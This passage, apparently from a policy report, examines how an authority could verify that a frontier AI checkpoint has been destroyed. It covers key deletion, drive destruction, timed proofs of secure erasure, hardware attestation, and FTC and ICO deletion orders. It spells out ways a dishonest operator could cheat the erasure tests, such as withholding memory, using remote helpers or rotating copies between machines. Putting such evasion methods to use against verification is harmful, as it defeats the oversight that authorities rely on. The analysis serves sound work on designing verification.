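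Giving each training run its own master key would avoid much of this trouble. The operator could then destroy the key without first moving any other data, and any re-encryption after the order would look suspicious. The operator would have to set up the key before saving the first checkpoint, preferably with the shortest permitted waiting period for key deletion.

### Physical destruction

Shredding drives is a poor fit for cloud storage because the disks that hold a checkpoint also hold other people's data. Suppose a 14 TB checkpoint takes up 19.6 TB with erasure coding and is spread over 2,000 disks of 20 TB each. Shredding them all would destroy 40,000 TB of storage, of which the checkpoint occupied 0.05%. Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for archiving a data centre's traffic implies a disk price of about €18 per terabyte, so replacing the 2,000 disks would cost roughly €700,000. The operator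 would also have to move everyone else's data off the disks first, under supervision to ensure that it did not move the checkpoint too.

Replacing an exabyte of storage that uses the same erasure coding would cost about €25 million. A large developer could afford that, but would need time to obtain and install the new disks. Flash drives usually cost more per terabyte than hard disks, so destroying the local drives in a GPU cluster would cost more for the same capacity.

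Chandramouli and Hibbard list five ways to destroy a storage device: breaking it into tiny particles, burning it to ash, melting it, grinding it and shredding it. Modern drives store data so densely that a small fragment can hold a lot of it, and the July draft advises against grinding or shredding for all but the least sensitive data. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it can leave parts that a laboratory could still read.

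Google follows an older version of the guide. Its staff overwrite a retired hard drive with zeros and check that nothing remains. If they cannot erase a drive, they crush or shred it. Google also uses full-disk encryption, which should make a surviving fragment unreadable as long as nobody has the key. An authority might accept shredding for encrypted drives on that condition, but it would do better to insist on burning or melting unencrypted ones.

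Physical destruction is most useful for drives that no longer work. A broken drive may not respond to a delete, overwrite or erase command, but a laboratory might still be able to read it. Some drives are bound to fail during a long training run, and technicians replace them. A drive removed in the second month could still contain shards of a checkpoint and be in a storeroom or at the manufacturer's repair centre when the destruction order arrives. Google tracks every drive by barcode from purchase to destruction. An authority could ask any operator for similar records and account for each drive that had left the cluster since training began.

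## How an operator can prove erasure to someone who does not trust it

An operator can show an authority that an erase command returned "success", but this is weak evidence, because a drive can report success without erasing its data, as Wei and colleagues found. In a proof of secure erasure, the authority instead has the device fill its entire memory with data the authority chooses, and then asks for some of it back. If a device with 100 GB of memory can return any part of 100 GB of random data, it has no room left for a model.

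### The original protocol

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced proofs of secure erasure as a way to clean malware off cheap sensors before installing new software. In the simplest version, a trusted computer sends the sensor as many random bits as its memory can hold, and the sensor stores them and sends them back. Random data doesn't compress, so a sensor that kept 1 KB of malware would have no room for 1 KB of the random data and could not return it. This holds however much computing power the malware has.

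Sending everything back takes time, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version in which the sensor returns only a keyed hash, a short value computed from the data and a key. The key arrives last, and the sensor can't start the calculation without it, so it has to store all the data until then. With an ordinary hash, the sensor could update the hash as the data arrived and discard each piece. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data to the sensor took about 59 seconds, and computing the keyed hash took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the algorithm.

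The proof assumes that nobody has altered the sensor's hardware and that the sensor gets no outside help during the test. These assumptions are reasonable when the sensor's owner is honest and suspects only malware. Under a destruction order, the operator is the suspect, and it could install extra memory or have a neighbouring machine answer the test. Perito and Tsudik remark that no software test can succeed against modified hardware. An authority would therefore have to inspect the machines and establish how much memory each has before a test could prove erasure.

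The filler can also be useful data. Perito and Tsudik suggest sending the new software in encrypted form, which looks random to a sensor without the key, and releasing the key after the test. Something similar might work for shared storage, where the operator can't just overwrite the disks because they also hold other people's data. The authority could encrypt that data with a fresh key, have the disks store the result as filler, and release the key afterwards. But all the data would have to pass through a machine that the authority trusts, which would take a very long time for an exabyte. For now, proofs of erasure suit GPU machines and their local drives much better than object storage.

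### Filler that the device computes itself

*Memory Wipes* (2026), a report on experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design, puts the memory and disks of one rack of AI machines at about 500 TB. Sending that much random data over a 400-gigabit link would take nearly three hours. Later protocols avoid this by sending only a short random seed, from which the device computes the data to fill its memory and disks.

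This creates a new way to cheat. If a device can compute the filler once, it can do so again, so a dishonest operator might keep the model, discard some of the filler and regenerate whatever the authority asks for. The protocol therefore has to make regeneration slow and leave little time for it. The version that Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe has three steps:

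1. The authority sends a fresh seed. The device computes the prescribed values and stores them until its memory is full.
2. The authority picks a location at random, asks for the value stored there and times the answer. It repeats this for many locations.
3. The authority accepts the proof only if every answer was correct and arrived within the time limit.

The prescribed values come from a graph of hashes, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never loop back. Each point has a value, called its label. The device computes the label of point v by hashing the point's number together with the labels of the points p₁ to pₖ whose arrows lead into it:

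L(v) = H(v, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

The seed determines which hash function H the device uses, so nobody can compute the labels before the test. Computing a label also requires the earlier labels that lead into it.

A simple chain of points would not be enough, because a cheater could keep every tenth label, use the other 90% of the memory for a model, and regenerate any missing label with at most nine hashes. Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph with many more connections, from which the device stores only labels that are slow to regenerate. If the device should store m labels but has room for only c, then whichever labels it keeps, at least m − c of the required ones will each take at least γ (gamma) hashes in sequence to regenerate.

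Let q be the number of hashes a cheater can compute within the time limit. The test is secure if q < γ, because the cheater then runs out of time before regenerating a missing label. More processors would not help much, since each hash in the sequence depends on the previous result.

The device also needs working space to compute the labels, and a cheater could hide data there. Bursuc and colleagues therefore chose a graph whose labels the device can compute almost entirely within the memory it is filling.

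*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compares seven protocols on three small microcontrollers. The seven include two earlier designs with computed filler, by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2011) and by Karvelas and Kiayias (2014). The table gives the results for six of the seven on the fastest chip, each with the fastest hash function available.

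| Protocol | Source of the filler | Share of memory erased | Withstands a distant helper? | Time for 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Sent | All, but without a formal proof | No | 23.2 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | Computed | All | No | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Computed | 1/32 | No | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | Sent | 90% | Yes | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, full graph | Computed | 90% | Yes | 8.7 s |
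| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter graph | Computed | 90% | Yes | 7.2 s |

The protocols that send the filler were slowest on this chip because of its Bluetooth connection. They were among the fastest on the other two chips, which had a simpler Bluetooth module. The 2011 protocol did well, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the memory size, which would rule it out for a GPU machine. The 90% figure comes from using 71 challenges, and more would raise it.

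### How many locations to check

Suppose a cheater withholds a fraction f of the memory, meaning that it stores something other than the prescribed data there. A random challenge misses the withheld part with probability 1 − f. All k challenges miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of catching the cheater is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Perito and Tsudik apply this formula to a sensor with 5,120 blocks of memory. They give a detection rate of 99.94% for 512 challenges with 1% of the blocks withheld, but the formula gives 99.4%.

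An operator who hides a trillion-parameter model's 16-bit weights, which take up 2 TB, on a 500 TB rack must withhold 0.4% of the rack's capacity. To catch this 99% of the time, the authority needs to make k random queries, where 0.996ᵏ is at most 0.01. That gives k = ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.996, or about 1,150. If each answer takes at most a millisecond, the whole check takes little more than a second.

| Hidden in a 500 TB rack | Share withheld | Challenges for a 99% chance of detection | Time at 1 ms each |
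|---|---|---|---|
| 14 TB (full checkpoint) | 2.8% | 163 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 TB (16-bit weights) | 0.4% | 1,149 | 1.1 seconds |
| 0.5 TB (4-bit weights) | 0.1% | 4,603 | 4.6 seconds |
| 1 GB | 0.0002% | 2.3 million | 38 minutes |

The operator would gain nothing by splitting the model across racks. If it hid 20 GB in each of 100 racks, 1,150 challenges to every rack would still give about a 99% chance that at least one rack would fail.

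The mathematics is less settled for computed filler than for random data. Bursuc and colleagues prove almost the same formula for cheaters that may store anything but never guess a label. In their example, a device that hides 6 KB of its 100 KB has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing 112 challenges. The proven bound is weaker for cheaters that may also guess. With 32-byte labels and a 500 TB rack, it gives no guarantee unless the cheater withholds more than about 23% of the memory. Bursuc and colleagues consider the restriction to non-guessing cheaters plausible, and say that closing the gap between the two results needs more work. Longer labels would also narrow the gap. The 1,150 figure rests partly on the assumption that cheaters don't guess.

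### Amodo Design's experiments

Amodo Design first tried Bursuc and colleagues' method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer with 2 GB of memory. The program filled more than 1,900 MB of that memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. The program had to leave room for the operating system, and errors about which memory was in use could crash the machine.

The company then ran tests with a 32-core AMD processor and Nvidia's H200 GPU. The processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second. At that speed, filling 130 GiB from a single large graph would take about 61 hours. The processor would have to compute 9.1 trillion labels to fill memory that holds 4.4 billion, because most labels in the graph serve only to make the final ones hard to regenerate.

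Amodo Design therefore divided the memory into small pieces, each with its own graph. A smaller graph needs fewer temporary labels, but its final labels are quicker to regenerate, so the time limit determines how small the pieces can be. The company assumed a limit of 1 millisecond, in which the processor could compute 40,900 hashes. γ must be a power of two in this design, and the smallest one above 40,900 is 65,536. Each piece holds 65,536 labels of 32 bytes, or 2 MiB. The authority only has to compute the pieces it plans to ask about, at most 1,150 (2.4 GB) in the example above.

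The GPU uses a different hash function suited to GPUs, with a γ of 32,768. Amodo Design picked each function for its speed. The company says that using two functions also prevents an operator from using the GPU to regenerate labels for the processor's memory, or the reverse.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing speed of the processor | 40.9 million per second | Measured |
| Time limit for an answer | 1 ms | Assumed |
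| Hashes possible within the limit (q) | 40,900 | Calculated |
| Hashes needed to regenerate a label (γ) | 65,536 | Chosen |
| Filling the memory of a GB200 tray | 43 minutes | Extrapolated |
| Average write speed of a 1 TB drive | 160 MiB per second | Measured |
| Filling that drive | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Filling a GB200 system, including 15 TB of disks | Over 24 hours | Extrapolated |

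A GB200 tray is one unit in a rack of Nvidia's GB200 hardware. Amodo Design did not test one, but scaled up its results from the smaller equipment. These are the company's corrected figures, because its original calculation of the times ignored part of the rule that the device may store only labels that are slow to regenerate.

The margin between 40,900 and 65,536 is narrow. Regenerating a label would take the tested processor 1.6 milliseconds, so an operator with hardware or software more than 1.6 times as fast could cheat. Doubling γ would double the margin and, by Amodo Design's rule for the number of temporary labels, lengthen the fill by only about 13%. The authority could also shorten the time limit, since the company expects real answers to take microseconds.

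The disks are a bigger problem. The test drive initially reached its advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second, but after about 12 GiB its fast cache was apparently full and the speed fell to between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Each machine that Microsoft uses for OpenAI has 36 TiB of flash, which would take 2.7 days to fill at 160 MiB per second. Writing to several drives at once might be much faster, but Amodo Design has not yet tested this.

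A 24-hour test is too long for researchers who want to wipe working machines regularly so that nobody can secretly train on them, because the machines have to stop each time. A destruction order requires the test only once, and even three days of downtime would cost little compared with the training run.

### Keeping other machines from helping

A device that had discarded some of the filler could still pass if another machine kept that filler and answered on the device's behalf. *ASSURED* (2018), a later paper that Tsudik co-wrote, notes that these proofs work only if the verifier has a direct connection to the device. Bursuc and colleagues relax the requirement for complete isolation. They allow a helper with unlimited computing power to send the device anything between challenges, as long as the helper is too far away to receive a challenge and return the answer in time.

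With a limit of 1 millisecond, a helper machine up to 100 km away could in principle answer in time, because light travels about 200 km through glass fibre in that period. According to Cankaya, fetching data from another machine's memory over a fast network inside a data centre takes 1 to 2 microseconds, while reading it locally takes 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds. A timer attached directly to the server could probably detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration. Until there is one, inspectors would have to unplug the network cables or make sure that no connected machine has room to store the data.

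If the authority wipes machines one after another, the operator could keep the checkpoint on machine B while machine A passes the test, then move it to A while B is tested. Amodo Design concludes that the wipe has to cover every disk and machine simultaneously. The fills can start and finish at different times, as long as each machine keeps its filler until the slowest drive is full and the authority then challenges all of them together. At that moment, none of the tested machines has space to store filler for another. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

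### How much memory the test has to cover

Some memory always escapes the test, because the device needs an operating system, drivers and the erasure program itself. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer considers an operator that secretly trains models on machines meant only for serving customers, and estimates that a wipe would have to cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory. In the example given, a 1 GB model is hidden on a rack with 100 GPUs of 192 GB each, where it would occupy 1 ÷ 19,200, or about 0.005%, of the GPU memory. The wipe would actually need to cover about 99.995%, since 99.99% coverage would leave 1.9 GB untouched.

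A frontier checkpoint is much larger than 1 GB, so a single rack could leave out more memory than that and still have no room for one. But the operator can spread the checkpoint across a cluster. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 192 GB each, 0.01% of the GPU memory is 1.9 TB, which is nearly enough for the 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model and almost four times what a 4-bit copy needs. Even Clymer's threshold would be too loose for a cluster that size.

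Amodo Design expects that a minimal version of Linux could leave less than 1 GiB of a system's memory unfilled. Across 2,048 machines, about as many as Meta needed for Llama 3, that could still add up to 2.2 TB. Clymer thinks memory wipes may also be impractical because outsiders may not know about all the memory in a developer's hardware, including memory that only the firmware can reach. In a later note, Clymer was more optimistic about developing such measures quickly.

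After a destruction order, the machines do not have to keep running, which gives the authority an advantage that Clymer's inspectors would lack. Once the machines have passed the test, the authority can cut the power while the disks are still full. This erases anything hidden in the unfilled part of ordinary or GPU memory, and the operator has nowhere on those machines to save it first. The test therefore matters most for the disks, which are also the slowest part to fill.

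### Trusting the chip instead

Hardware attestation avoids filling the memory but requires trust in the chip maker. A chip uses a secret key built into it to sign a report about the state of the machine, such as the software it is running. Nvidia runs a service that compares signed reports from its GPUs with a list of approved values. Operators typically use it once, at startup, before giving a machine secrets such as the key to an encrypted model.

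Some of this hardware can also erase memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines the security of Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which is meant to protect data even from the machine's operator. In this mode, a security engine on the GPU overwrites memory with zeros when a program no longer needs it. The engine first checks the command's signature so that untrusted software can't tamper with the command.

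*PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) bases proofs of erasure on attestation for the simplest microcontrollers. Its security services made the hardware only 0.4% larger, and the device took hundreds of milliseconds to prove that it had updated its software, erased its memory and restarted. Gil-Pons and colleagues' protocols took seconds on broadly similar chips, though the tests are not directly comparable.

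If the hardware had signed attestation reports throughout training, the authority might also learn whether only approved software had ever handled the weights, which filling the memory afterwards can't reveal. In principle, a chip could also certify that it had deleted one particular key, so the operator would not have to empty the whole machine.

All of this depends on the manufacturer's honesty and competence. Anyone who obtained a chip's signing key could forge a report of an erasure that never happened, and a design flaw might let an operator do the same. An American court might accept Nvidia's word about an American developer, but Cankaya thinks rival governments are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the vendors' own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" in a secure enclosure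 with the AI chip, so that the authority would not have to rely on the chip maker alone. The operator would need this equipment in place before the order arrived.

A proof of secure erasure requires less trust, but the authority still has to believe its own inspectors' count of the memory. A drive's manufacturer knows better than any inspector how many memory cells the drive has.

### What a passed test establishes

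When a group of machines passes, the authority knows that those machines had no room for the checkpoint during the challenges, except in memory the test could not reach. On flash drives, that memory includes the spare cells, where old data may survive. Bursuc and colleagues stress that their protocol is not a tool for erasing data beyond the reach of a forensic laboratory, so an authority worried about remnants would also have to purge or destroy the drives.

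The result goes out of date quickly, because an operator with another copy could load 2 TB of weights back onto a machine in 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. To rely on the result for longer, the authority would have to keep the machines sealed or disconnected, or monitor the data entering them.

Finding a machine empty does not prove that the checkpoint was ever there. Cankaya points out that the same kind of timed challenge can show that a machine holds certain data. If the authority had collected hashes of small pieces of the checkpoint during training, it could ask for random pieces before the fill and compare them with those hashes. It would then have evidence that a declared copy was on those machines before the test and that they had no room for it by the end, though the operator could still have a copy on another device.

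## What regulators and courts have accepted as proof of deletion

Regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models since 2019, and they have accepted a signed statement from someone at the company as proof that the models are gone. This is far simpler than a timed memory test. The clearest examples come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and privacy law. The FTC orders described here dealt with products such as face recognition, built on data that a company had obtained or used improperly, and none concerned a frontier model.

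### The FTC's orders

Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a law firm's survey of the cases, quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, as reasoning that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it. Because the remedy is meant to take away a commercial benefit, a forgotten backup that nobody uses hardly matters. The same backup would defeat an order meant to end a training run.

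Everalbum is the best-documented case. The company ran Ever, a photo storage app, and the FTC alleged that it had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days from May 7, 2021 to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It gave the company 90 days from the same date to delete face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) made without consent, and every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

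That last phrase defines a copy by its origin rather than its contents. A fine-tuned or merged descendant would count however much its weights had changed, and inspectors would not need to measure its abilities. But the order may not cover Adam's running averages, which are arguably neither a model nor an algorithm, and it does not define "delete or destroy". An operator using Google's cloud could therefore issue an ordinary delete command, swear after 90 days that the models were gone, and still have data in backups that Google may take about 180 days to clear. The order also leaves open whether destroying the encryption keys would have been enough.

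For each of the three deletions, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to file a sworn compliance report after a year and keep records for longer. The FTC could demand documents within ten days, interview anyone at the company who agreed to talk, and send staff posing as customers. The FTC also kept its ordinary legal powers to compel evidence. But the order did not require an outsider to examine the company's storage before the deletions counted as done.

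The compliance report is public because the World Privacy Forum, a privacy group, asked the FTC to publish it, and the agency agreed in its reply letter, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* (2021). The company, by then renamed Paravision, filed the report in May 2022. The report's only sentence on the deletion states that the company submitted its sworn written statements on time. The published version doesn't list the models, explain how they were erased, or mention an inspection. The company attached about 30 forms in which employees acknowledge receiving the order. The public therefore has better evidence that Paravision's managers were sent the order than that the models were deleted, although the sworn statements may have contained more.

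The FTC used nearly the same terms against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. According to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), the company had 30 days to destroy the data and 90 days to destroy any models developed with it, and again had to provide a sworn statement. It also paid a $1.5 million penalty. A federal court approved the order, so violating it could be contempt of court.

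Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. The settlement that the FTC announced in December 2023 required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos within 45 days, according to the HIPAA Journal. Its chief executive had to certify compliance every year. The announced terms required independent assessors to review the company's information security programme, but not to check the deletion. Telling third parties to delete seems a particularly weak safeguard here, because the FTC also complained that Rite Aid had carried out many security assessments of its suppliers orally and had no documents to back them up.

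The FTC has since become less keen on the remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". That day, the agency settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require any deletion. But in June the agency still ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data, as reported in Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

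Clarifai deleted the OkCupid material anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data, including three million photos. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not answer when Reuters asked how many models there were or how long they had been in use. Clarifai had held the photos for about twelve years, long enough for early models to have had many successors, and outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether it traced them all.

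| Case | What the company had to delete | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Facebook data and anything that originated from it, including algorithms | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement, plus a sworn list of recipients |
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos, face embeddings, models | 30 days for photos; 90 days for the rest | Sworn statements |
| WW International (2022) | Children's data, models | 30 days for data; 90 days for models | Sworn statement for the models |
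| Rite Aid (2023) | Images, derived data, models | 45 days for photos and videos | Yearly certification by the chief executive |
| Clarifai (2026) | Nothing, under the OkCupid settlement | None | Certificate to the FTC for the data; statement to a congressional office for the models |

### Cambridge Analytica

In the Cambridge Analytica case, investigators conducted searches after people had certified that they had deleted Facebook data. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app that collected data on the people who installed it and their friends. According to the SEC (2019), the American securities regulator, Kogan passed data on about 30 million users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Christopher Wylie, of the company Eunoia Technologies, also received data.

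When Facebook learned of this in 2015, it removed the app and demanded certificates of destruction from Kogan and everyone he had given data to. Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Wylie all certified that they had destroyed the data, according to Facebook (2018).

According to Business Insider, each signatory declared that the data had been "permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage" under their "direct or influential control". Mentioning redundant storage was sensible because it includes backups. Limiting the declaration to storage under the signatory's control left a large gap, because a copy in a former colleague's email would not make the statement false. The certificate from Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, was undated. The certificates went to a private company, so a false one did not carry the risk of prosecution that comes with a sworn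 statement to a regulator.

In March 2018, after claims that the data still existed, Facebook hired the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg to check. Facebook's *Pursuing Forensic Audits to Investigate Cambridge Analytica Claims* (2018) reports that Cambridge Analytica promised complete access to its servers, Kogan agreed verbally to an audit, and Wylie had so far declined. More than two years had passed since Facebook discovered the transfer, enough time to move or copy the data. Later that month, Britain's Channel 4 News reported that it had obtained a cache of the data from a Cambridge Analytica source, while the company still insisted it had deleted the data.

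By then the private auditors had stood down so that Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could search under a warrant. According to its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020), its staff reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Some of the devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed.

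The ICO found data in several places, including servers and Gmail accounts. There was evidence that people had shared it with staff at Cambridge Analytica, Eunoia Technologies, the University of Cambridge and the University of Toronto, sometimes through file-sharing sites. The ICO also found that Cambridge Analytica had planned to move its data offshore to avoid scrutiny, but the company stopped trading before it could do so.

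This evidence shows that copies survived, but it is weaker evidence of who lied. The ICO could not always establish whether a file had come from Kogan's app. It did not say in its letter when each copy was made, or whether the person holding it had signed a certificate. Some signatories may have believed that they had deleted everything they controlled. Whether they lied matters little to an authority trying to end a training run, because a copy forgotten in a Gmail account is as usable as one hidden deliberately.

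The scale of the search is also discouraging. The ICO's investigation ran from 2017 to 2020, though it also covered political parties, data brokers and the Brexit campaigns. The 800-billion-parameter training run in Lockwood's study sent about 400 terabytes a day to shared storage, so in less than two days it would have produced as much data as the ICO reviewed. Automated fingerprinting would speed up the search of a modern cluster, but it would not help investigators read an encrypted laptop or get information from an executive who refuses to talk.

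The ICO still relied partly on certificates, requiring the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their data. For the material it held, it ensured that data, models and derivatives were safely destroyed where necessary before it returned equipment to the company's administrators. It also arranged for its forensic contractor to destroy items that no owner would claim. Such destruction is much better evidence than a certificate because the regulator had the devices in its possession, but it covers only the devices that the regulator had found.

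The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, issued in November 2019, required more than the agency's later order against Everalbum. The company had to hand over computer equipment for copying, with the passwords. It also had to give the FTC the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom it had shared the data. Such a list lets an authority question people who have no reason to protect the company. But Cambridge Analytica had not contested the case and had already stopped operating, so few people still had much to lose by ignoring the order.

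### When the law forbids deletion

Courts often need files that another authority wants destroyed. The Everalbum order allowed for this by letting the company keep anything that a law, a court order or the rules on preserving evidence required it to keep, provided that it described the material in detail and named the obligation. Once the obligation ended, the company had 30 days to delete the material and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Similarly, the Cambridge Analytica order started the deletion deadline for files that the ICO had seized when the company got them back.

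A legal duty to preserve evidence can override a company's usual deletion practices. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had infringed its copyright by training models on its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI normally removes those conversations within 30 days. Its duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved.

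The order covered conversations but not model weights. Saved answers can be used to train another model through distillation, however, so a court that preserved the logs of a model due to be deleted would also preserve some of that model's abilities.

In the same lawsuit, the *Times* asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models and training sets that contain its work. American copyright law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, and of items used to reproduce them, as part of a final judgment. The court will therefore consider the request only if the newspaper wins. Even then, the judge could choose a milder remedy, and the two sides could dispute whether a model is a copy of the articles. Until the case is decided, a party that wants a model destroyed may need it preserved as evidence.

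The settlement between Anthropic and the authors who sued it in *Bartz v. Anthropic* requires the destruction of only files. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies made from those downloads. It must destroy them within 30 days after final judgment, except for anything it has a legal duty to preserve. In mid-May 2026, a judge was still considering the settlement, so the 30 days had not begun.

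The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete any model. The authors were in a weak position to demand it, because Judge William Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, while building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Destroying the books does not remove what the models learned from them. The settlement is also a weak precedent for finding weights, because the titles and sources of the books were already known from the lawsuit.

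A preservation duty gives an operator a lawful reason to keep a checkpoint, and the operator can't escape it by closing an account, as it could with a technical retention lock. The authority could ask the court to take custody of a single encrypted copy and release the operator from its duty to preserve. This would leave one copy in a known place, but the court would have to protect a file that many people might want to steal. If the dispute were only about which model the operator had trained, a hash or a small fingerprint might be enough evidence, and the court could allow the weights to be deleted.

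### What a sworn certificate proves

Signing a false statement under penalty of perjury is a crime only if the signatory knows it is false. A deletion certificate sworn this way is therefore evidence of what the signatory believes. A chief executive relying on an engineer's word can honestly swear that every copy is gone. The engineer may have checked the main object storage without knowing about a drive sent for repair during training.

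That belief is most reliable about whether staff ran the delete command on each listed copy, less reliable about whether the list is complete, and least reliable about undeclared copies, which no single employee can rule out. The FTC's certificates don't cover how much it would cost to rebuild the model.

An authority could get more from certificates by requesting several, each limited to what the signatory knows. The storage administrators could swear to the list of accounts and the deletion dates, the head of training to which other teams had received weights, and the cloud provider to the state of its backups and keys. Each statement should describe the search as well as its result. Someone who has to write down which systems they checked is more likely to notice one they missed, and a specific false statement is easier to prosecute than a general one.

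The penalty behind a deletion certificate also has to be large enough to deter violations. The FTC told the World Privacy Forum that it cannot seek civil penalties for a first violation of the law it had used against Everalbum, but a company that breaks an existing order can face heavy ones. Facebook paid $5 billion for violating a 2012 order, according to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. The ICO prosecuted Cambridge Analytica's affiliate SCL Elections for ignoring an enforcement notice, and the company was fined only £18,000.

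Suppose a company expects a $5 billion penalty if an authority discovers a hidden checkpoint, and puts the chance of discovery at 10%. The expected penalty is $500 million, so a company that cared only about money would keep the checkpoint if it were worth more than that. At a 50% chance, the threshold would be $2.5 billion. An £18,000 fine would not deter such a company even if discovery were certain.

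Two things make the odds worse for a company than such a sum suggests. First, its staff may report the lie. If 30 people know about a hidden copy and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. These figures are invented, but in the Cambridge Analytica affair an insider did give journalists the data. The person who signs also risks prison, while most of the profit from the lie would go to shareholders. Second, a company makes money from a model mainly by selling access to it, and the answers customers receive could reveal which model they were using. A checkpoint that has to stay secret is therefore worth much less to a business, though the company could still use it for internal research or to train a successor.

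For these reasons, a sworn certificate may be adequate against a solvent company in a country with working courts and a government that wants the model destroyed. The government can search the company's offices, protect whistleblowers and prosecute the chief executive.

None of this works against a state. A government that secretly keeps a checkpoint will not prosecute an official for lying about it on the government's instructions, and a foreign court usually cannot. Employees who revealed the copy would risk prison for disclosing a secret, whereas employees of an ordinary company might get legal protection. A state also gives up less by keeping the copy secret, because an intelligence agency or weapons laboratory can use a model for years without selling access to anyone. Other states could respond with sanctions or by restarting their own training, but only if they discovered the lie.

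The FTC's orders let Everalbum and Cambridge Analytica keep material for as long as a government agency requested it. This exception is a reasonable way to protect evidence in a domestic privacy case, but it would defeat an international agreement. If two rival governments had agreed to destroy their most capable models, either could use the same clause to have its own developer keep a copy, and the developer's sworn statement would still be true. When governments that distrust each other have agreed to give up weapons, they have usually wanted inspections as well as declarations.

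## Whether anyone can show that no copy is left

An operator can convince inspectors that it has erased every copy on its list and still have one elsewhere. No test of the listed devices can rule that out. But an authority may not need certainty, and weapons inspectors have often had to judge how likely it was that a government had hidden something.

### The argument that it is impossible

The argument is short:

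1. Anyone who can read ordinary digital data can copy it exactly.
2. Copying need not leave any trace on the original.
3. A proof of erasure concerns only the devices that someone tested.
4. Therefore no proof of erasure can rule out a copy on another device.

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) uses a safe to illustrate why deletion is hard to prove. If Alice gives Bob a locked safe and he returns it unopened, he can no longer see what is inside. If Alice sends an encrypted file instead, Bob can keep a copy and read it if the key is ever revealed.

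People can copy ordinary data, and even a copy of the weights rounded to lower precision usually works. An authority can at most slow copying, for instance by limiting unexplained traffic out of a data centre.

Copying a file only requires reading it, which doesn't change it, so examining the original will never reveal how often someone has copied it. Copying can still leave traces elsewhere, such as a log entry, a burst of network traffic, a missing drive or a colleague's memory of it. An operator can avoid or remove many of these traces but may overlook one.

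A proof of erasure covers only the devices tested, and the limit on how many can be tested is a practical one. If an authority could test every storage device in the world at the same moment, it could rule out any remaining copy. That is infeasible when a trillion-parameter model's weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, but it might be feasible for one sealed building. If a model had only ever existed in a data centre whose traffic the authority had recorded and whose doors it had guarded since the first day of training, testing every device in the building would come close to ruling out another copy. The remaining doubt would be about the guards and the recording. For a model trained without that supervision, such tests can't rule out a copy elsewhere, though this leaves open how likely one is.

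### The quantum exception

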